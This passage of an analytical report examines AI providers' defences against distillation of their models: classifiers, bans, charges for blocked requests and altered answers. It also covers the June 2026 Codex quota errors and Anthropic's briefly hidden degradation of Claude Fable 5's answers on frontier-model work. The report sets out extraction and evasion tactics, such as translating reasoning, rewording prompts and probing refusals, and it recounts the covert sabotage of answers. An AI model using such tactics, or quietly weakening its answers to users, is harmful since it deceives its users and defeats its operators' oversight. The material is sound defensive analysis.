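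### A classifier, usage limits and bans

Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier to detect attempts to extract reasoning. According to 许, it has caught people asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside particular tags. Two-stage systems usually run a quick check on every request and a more careful one on the few that the first check flags. For example, if the first stage wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirmed 4% of those, the overall false-positive rate would be 0.08%.

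Anthropic states a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, a program that made 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. The errors probably affect certain customers more often, such as a language-teaching service that asks Claude to explain its answers in several languages. The false-positive rate does not measure how many extraction attempts the classifier misses, and neither 许 nor Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives that figure.

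According to both reports, accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning face stricter usage limits, but neither specifies how much stricter or for how long. Like the designs described earlier, these limits depend on a user's record, but it is a record of extraction attempts rather than uncertain answers. They cannot slow an attacker who uses each account only once or twice, which is close to what the users in OpenAI's case did.

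Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often within two hours of the start of a campaign, according to Radar Digital. Fast bans make ordinary rate limits much more effective. If an account can make r requests an hour and the operator bans it after T hours, it gets at most rT answers, so a campaign of Q exchanges needs at least

Q / (rT)

accounts. With a limit of 1,000 requests a minute, the lowest figure in Anthropic's standard tiers, and a ban after two hours, an account could make 120,000 requests. A campaign of 16 million exchanges would then need only 133 accounts, although limits on the volume of text would raise that number. If new accounts could make only one request a minute for their first few hours, the campaign would need 133,000 accounts. Most honest customers could tolerate a few slow hours more easily than a permanent quota.

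### Charging for blocked requests

Since 24 September, Anthropic has again charged for some blocked requests, but only when the safeguard that blocked them has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Under this charge, a distiller who keeps rewording a prompt until one version gets past the classifier pays for every failed attempt as well as the successful one.

The effect depends on how often the classifier blocks a user. Suppose that an answered request costs c, a blocked one costs a fraction k of that, and the classifier blocks a share b of the user's requests. The average cost of each answer is

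c × (1 + kb / (1 − b)).

If blocked requests cost as much as answered ones (k = 1), an honest customer with 0.1% of requests blocked pays 0.1% more per answer. A distiller with half of them blocked pays twice as much, and one with 99% blocked pays 100 times as much. These multiples are probably too high, because a blocked request produces no output text. If a blocked request cost a fifth as much as an answered one (k = 0.2), the distiller with 99% blocked would pay about 21 times as much. Opening more accounts does not reduce this cost, since the charge applies to each request, whichever account sends it.

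Radar Digital notes that honest customers also pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. An extra 0.1% hardly matters to most of them, but a customer whose normal work looks like extraction could lose far more. A provider that charges for its own mistakes also has less reason to correct them. The 0.1% condition limits this problem somewhat, although Anthropic measures the rate itself.

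On balance, the defences seem to have cost Anthropic money. 许 reports that the company gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. Customers who broke any of its rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to a stock-market filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Distillers account for an unknown part of that.

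### What the fall of 90% to 99% measures

On 12 October, Anthropic said that early evidence pointed to a fall of around 90% to 99% in the amount of data harvested by distillers. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes it more precisely as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The figure therefore covers only reasoning, not the ordinary answers that distillers can also train on. The 16 million reported in February were exchanges rather than tokens, so the two figures cannot be combined to estimate how much copying continues.

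The estimate is Anthropic's own and depends on how well the company can recognise extraction. As a hypothetical example, suppose that before the new measures Anthropic could see 90 of every 100 reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, and that the measures cut those 90 to 0.9, a fall of 99%. If the ten unseen tokens remained, the total would have fallen from 100 to 10.9, or by 89%. If some distillers had switched to methods that Anthropic could not see and the unseen tokens had doubled to 20, the total would have fallen by 79%. Successful evasion would therefore make the published figure overstate the reduction.

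Anthropic also had little time to collect evidence, with at most six weeks of data on the restriction on editing conversations, which began on 31 August, and less than three on the charges, which began on 24 September. Because the measures started at different times and overlapped, a single before-and-after figure cannot show how much the usage limits or charges contributed, and closing the loophole may account for most of the change.

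According to Radar Digital, Anthropic admitted that it had not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the full set of defences, and that it did not know how long the results would last. The attackers in February had replaced banned accounts and redirected their traffic within a day of a new release, so they would probably adapt to these measures too. Anthropic also warned, 许 reports, that distillers can turn to less protected models if other providers do not act. A large fall in copying at one company could then mean a much smaller fall overall.

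### Usage signals and altered answers

The joint advisory recommends that US companies look for suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. NSA, CISA and FBI name three usage patterns: heavy use compared with what a subscription normally supports, new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large company. The agencies say distillers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which fits these patterns. But a start-up launching a product might also use its full allowance on the first day, and the four-prompt users in OpenAI's case would have shown none of these patterns.

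The agencies also advise companies to share information, because distillers spread their work over several providers, cloud platforms and resellers. Activity that looks ordinary to each company may look suspicious when they combine their records. Resellers that hide customers' details make distillers harder to detect, and some distillers automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks them.

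The agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter responses when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. This resembles Adaptive Misinformation, except that the change is triggered by suspicion about the user rather than low confidence in the answer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to do this by adjusting the probabilities from which the model picks each next token. This makes the model's written reasoning much less useful for training a copy while keeping the model useful to its users.

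Distillers are likely to check for such changes. The advisory says they use sophisticated systems to evaluate the quality of answers and so detect countermeasures. They can run a program the model wrote and discard it if it fails. If alteration broke 30% of programs and the tests caught every broken one, a distiller would need about 1.4 times as many queries to get the same amount of good data. Changes that leave the program working but make its reasoning harder to learn from would be more difficult to filter out.

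A customer whom the provider wrongly suspected would usually have no such testing system and no reason to build one. A customer who can see the intervention can at least complain. In June, Willison (2026) quoted a statement from Anthropic implying that its interventions against distillation were visible to users, unlike another set of safeguards it had just introduced. Anthropic had also said in February that it was developing ways to make outputs less useful for illicit copying without degrading the service for legitimate customers. To do both, it would have to recognise distillers very accurately or find changes that affect only training.

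### Why the model's confidence is a poor signal here

None of these measures, as the companies and agencies describe them, depends on how confident the model is in its answer:

| Measure | What triggers it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier | A request that seems to seek hidden reasoning | Block, with a charge since 24 September |
| Anthropic's tighter limits | Repeated extraction attempts from an account | Lower usage limits |
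| Anthropic's check on edited conversations | A change to the text before a thinking block | Error, or removal of the block |
| OpenAI's bans | Prompts that fit the extraction pattern | Loss of the account |
| The agencies' advice | Suspicious prompts, accounts, networks or usage | Subtly altered answers |

An operator could measure confidence if it wanted to. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary each time it chooses the next one, and the operator could calculate the entropy at each step and average it over the answer. (Multiplying the probabilities together would mostly measure length. If the model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 99%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.004%.)

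The average would still be weak evidence of who was asking, because a given prompt produces the same probabilities whether an honest analyst or a distiller sends it. Unlike attackers who have to send an image classifier unusual inputs, the distillers in Anthropic's February account could use the same kinds of prompts as the company's best customers.

Entropy in text also depends heavily on the task. Many different words could come next in a story, but often only one or two could in a computer program. Suppose a story averages 2 bits per token and a program 0.3, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, which makes the maximum entropy 16.6 bits. The earlier charge of 1 + 9h then comes to 2.1 units for the story and 1.2 for the program. A novelist would be charged almost twice as much as a distiller who wanted programs, which both the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns targeted.

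A throttle that acted on low confidence would probably have slowed the prompts in OpenAI's case even less. When a model copies out text that it can already read, nearly every token follows from the original, so its confidence should be very high. A throttle that acted on very high confidence would have slowed those attackers, but also people who asked the model to correct a few spelling mistakes in a long document.

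Someone searching for a decision boundary wants answers the model is nearly undecided about, but a distiller mainly wants good answers to imitate. The model is probably right more often when it is confident, so penalising uncertain answers would push the distiller towards confident ones, which are the most useful for training.

Confidence might still be useful alongside other evidence. Thousands of variations on one prompt could produce an unusually narrow range of average entropies, and an operator could compare these ranges across accounts much as *HODA* compares histograms of difficulty. But a company that uses a model only to process one kind of invoice would probably produce a narrow range too.

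## Ordinary users caught by abuse controls: two incidents of June 2026

In June 2026, abuse controls at OpenAI and Anthropic affected customers doing ordinary work. OpenAI's abuse and fraud systems rate-limited some accounts by mistake. Anthropic deliberately weakened one model's answers on one subject without telling users. Neither company said the model's confidence played a role, but an operator who throttled on confidence would also have to decide what to tell users and how to make up for mistakes.

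### Codex quotas that ran out early

Subscribers to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had a weekly allowance and a smaller one for each five-hour period, and a dashboard showed what percentage they had used. On 25 June, Nefish (2026), a subscriber writing on OpenAI's community forum, reported losing nearly 30% of a week's allowance in an afternoon of barely using Codex. Nefish had checked for unknown devices, logins and running tasks but found no explanation. IT之家's *OpenAI成立“应急小组”，调查用户Codex额度消耗速度过快问题* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes a software engineer on the $200 plan whose allowance had always lasted through a week of intensive work but now ran out in a day, two days in a row.

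OpenAI began investigating on 26 June at 17:04 UTC, according to the log in Pulsetic's *Codex Usage Limits Depleting Faster Than Expected* (2026). At 23:24, OpenAI wrote that some of the reports were due to its abuse and fraud prevention systems "incorrectly rate limiting certain accounts", and that the impact appeared limited. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said at about that time that he suspected the same cause. On 28 June the team searched its logs for other causes, and OpenAI reset every user's limits. It marked the incident resolved the next day.

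Sottiaux gave a fuller explanation on 30 June, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI explained why Codex was burning credits faster than usual*. He said that Codex had been doing more background work than intended. Its automatic code review and its subagents, which handle parts of a task, sometimes ran twice or retried too aggressively after an error. The dashboard also showed some activity that OpenAI had not charged for. OpenAI fixed these faults and reset everyone's limits again.

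OpenAI confirmed that its abuse controls had wrongly limited some accounts, but its status updates did not give the number of accounts. Faults in the background work probably caused many of the other complaints.

Customers could hardly tell these causes apart. If an abuse control cut an account's allowance to a fifth of its normal size, a task that normally used 4% of the allowance would use 20%, and the dashboard would look the same if Codex had run the task five times. 虎嗅网's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) adds that the usage record included unfinished and throttled requests, so a wrongly limited customer could see usage rise while getting no work done.

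Another wave of complaints came in August. Sottiaux said most of the affected users had used sub2api, which turns a subscription into API access that many people can share (IT之家, *OpenAI 回应 Codex 使用限制*, 2026). OpenAI does not support such sharing, and its anti-fraud system flags it. The other users' limits may have fallen by mistake or for an unrelated reason.

### What a reset pays back

Because OpenAI reset everyone's limits, it didn't have to work out whose accounts it had wrongly limited, and no customer had to file a claim. But a reset restores whatever share of the allowance a customer has used, whatever the reason, so someone who had used 90% through heavy ordinary work gained nine times as much as someone who had used 10%. Abusers whom OpenAI had correctly flagged also gained. A reset the day before the weekly allowance refreshes is worth very little, so the Codex team also introduced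 resets that customers can save and use when they like, according to 虎嗅网.

The lost quota was not worth much. A week of the $200 monthly plan costs about $46, so the engineer who used up two weekly allowances in two days lost at most $92. Nefish, on the $100 plan, lost about $7. The interruption to their work probably harmed them more, and resetting the quota does not make up for it.

It also does not return money spent on extra usage. Customers who reach a limit can buy credits to continue, as *Beyond rate limits* (Cohen, 2026) describes. OpenAI could therefore earn money from a false alarm, as Anthropic can when it charges for a wrongly blocked request. There had already been a complaint on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Codex users report rapid quota drains since May 10*, that users were under pressure to buy credits without knowing what had used up their limits. An operator could remove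 the incentive by automatically refunding credits that customers bought while a mistaken limit applied.

### A safeguard that users could not see

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with additional safeguards. Classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice.

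Anthropic treated requests about building frontier language models differently. These included work on pretraining pipelines (the systems for a model's first and largest stage of training), specialised chips and training across many machines. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the system card, a 319-page safety document. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness without telling the user. The methods included rewriting the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity with "steering vectors", and fine-tuning only a small number of its parameters.

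Some reports confused the safeguards. WinBuzzer (2026) described the hidden one as a response to suspected distillation, but the system card listed distillation attempts among the cases that users could see. The hidden safeguard responded to the subject of a request, not to signs of copying.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would have weakened 30% of their requests, far above the 0.03% average. The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users, as AI developers may well be.

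### Two separate objections

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about scientists who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease and need help with the AI part of their work.

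Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning research without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, however frustrating, but considers the hidden one the damaging part. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help rivals build frontier models but treats the hidden safeguard as a serious mistake.

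Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, a day after the release, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but made it visible, which addressed only the second objection. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

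Anthropic had several reasons for keeping the classifier. According to its *System Card* (2026), it feared speeding up developers whose models would be as risky as its own but lack comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the classifier would stop those who ignored the terms. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a spokesperson said the safeguards also kept foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips.

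### The case for secrecy

Anthropic justified hiding the safeguard by arguing that people can probe a visible one. An attacker who receives a refusal learns that the classifier has flagged the prompt and can reword it until the refusals stop, as in a label-only evasion search.

If a service hides a reduction in quality, an attacker has to measure the answers to detect it. In an invented example, normal answers pass 80% of the attacker's tests and weakened ones pass 50%. The attacker would need about 36 answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. If the weakened answers passed 75%, the attacker would need about 1,090 of each. A smaller reduction is harder to detect but gives less protection, because slightly worse answers are still useful to the attacker.

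Hiding a safeguard can also benefit honest users. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and very few false positives, whereas a visible one has to withstand probing, which takes time to achieve. When it made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. It also acknowledged in the revised system card that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

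Whether this trade benefits users depends on how much each kind of mistake harms them. If a hidden safeguard wrongly weakened one request in 10,000 and a visible one wrongly blocked ten in 10,000, the hidden one would be better for users only if a hidden error did less than ten times as much harm as a visible refusal.

### The case against it

A silent error could easily do more than ten times as much harm as a refusal. A researcher who is refused can rephrase the request or use another model, which may take a few minutes. One who unknowingly receives a weakened design for a training system might spend days running it and then more time looking for the fault. The customer has also paid for the answer, and Engadget reports that researchers worried they had wasted tokens and money this way.

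Hidden safeguards also cast doubt on answers they do not affect. Anthropic had published the list of subjects, so a chip designer could not tell whether a poor answer from Fable 5 was an ordinary mistake or the result of Anthropic's intervention. A rival laboratory that tested the answers it collected, as distillers do, would have a better chance of finding out.

The same doubt affects anyone who evaluates the model. In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, the visible safeguards redirected 20.9% of Fable 5's trials to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. With 89 tasks, chance may explain part of these differences. An outside tester can count the visible redirections and allow for them, but a tester who encountered a hidden safeguard would see only a lower score and would probably attribute it to the model.

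### Notice and appeal

Under the revised policy, someone using Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps sees which model answered. A developer using the API gets no answer to a flagged request by default, but receives a standard category of reason for the refusal. The developer can write a program that tries another model or ask Anthropic to switch models automatically. Showing refusals openly therefore creates some work for developers. They had little time to try the new arrangement at first, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

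Codex users could see that their allowance was shrinking but not why. In the forum thread *Codex credits are draining while idle / not actively used*, a customer asked OpenAI's support staff to check the internal logs because Codex did not show enough detail about each session for users to check the charges themselves. The reply did not explain what had consumed the credits. Vaughan (2026), in *The Shared Agentic Credit Pool*, points out that Codex drew on the same credits as ChatGPT and several other products, so a customer who checked only Codex might miss the cause.

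Customers who aren't told why their usage was limited have nothing specific to appeal. One subscriber wrote in *Codex limits spark frustration among subscribers* that their weekly allowance, previously two to three billion tokens, had fallen to 488 million at best and to 38 million in some weeks. Support staff advised waiting for the next reset. That might help someone who had used Codex heavily, but if an abuse control had wrongly flagged the account, the next allowance could be just as small.

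An operator can give a reason without publishing the exact trigger. When Sottiaux named sub2api in August, customers learned which practice to avoid without resellers learning much about how OpenAI detected it. A service that throttled on confidence could similarly send a customer a daily notice that an unusual share of uncertain answers had lowered the account's limit. The notice would reveal little about any single answer, and a clinic that sends only difficult scans could use it to explain its situation to support staff.

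### Verified accounts

The clinic would be better off if it could explain its use of the service before the limit applied. Anthropic planned something like this for biology, with a trusted-access programme that would let vetted users with beneficial projects use the abilities that Fable 5 withholds. An operator could give verified hospitals or laboratories a higher limit on uncertain answers.

Vetting shifts some of the burden of errors from the customer to the operator, who has to check identities and projects. It also favours established institutions over students, start-ups and independent researchers, who have fewer credentials to show. In the dispute over Fable 5, vetting could help the cancer researchers Neyshabur had in mind, but a rival laboratory that proved its identity would only confirm Anthropic's reason for the restriction.

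Verification also gives attackers a reason to steal a trusted account or pay its owner for access. The operator would still have to cap verified accounts, though at a higher limit, and watch for changes in use, such as a hospital's account starting to send photographs of furniture.
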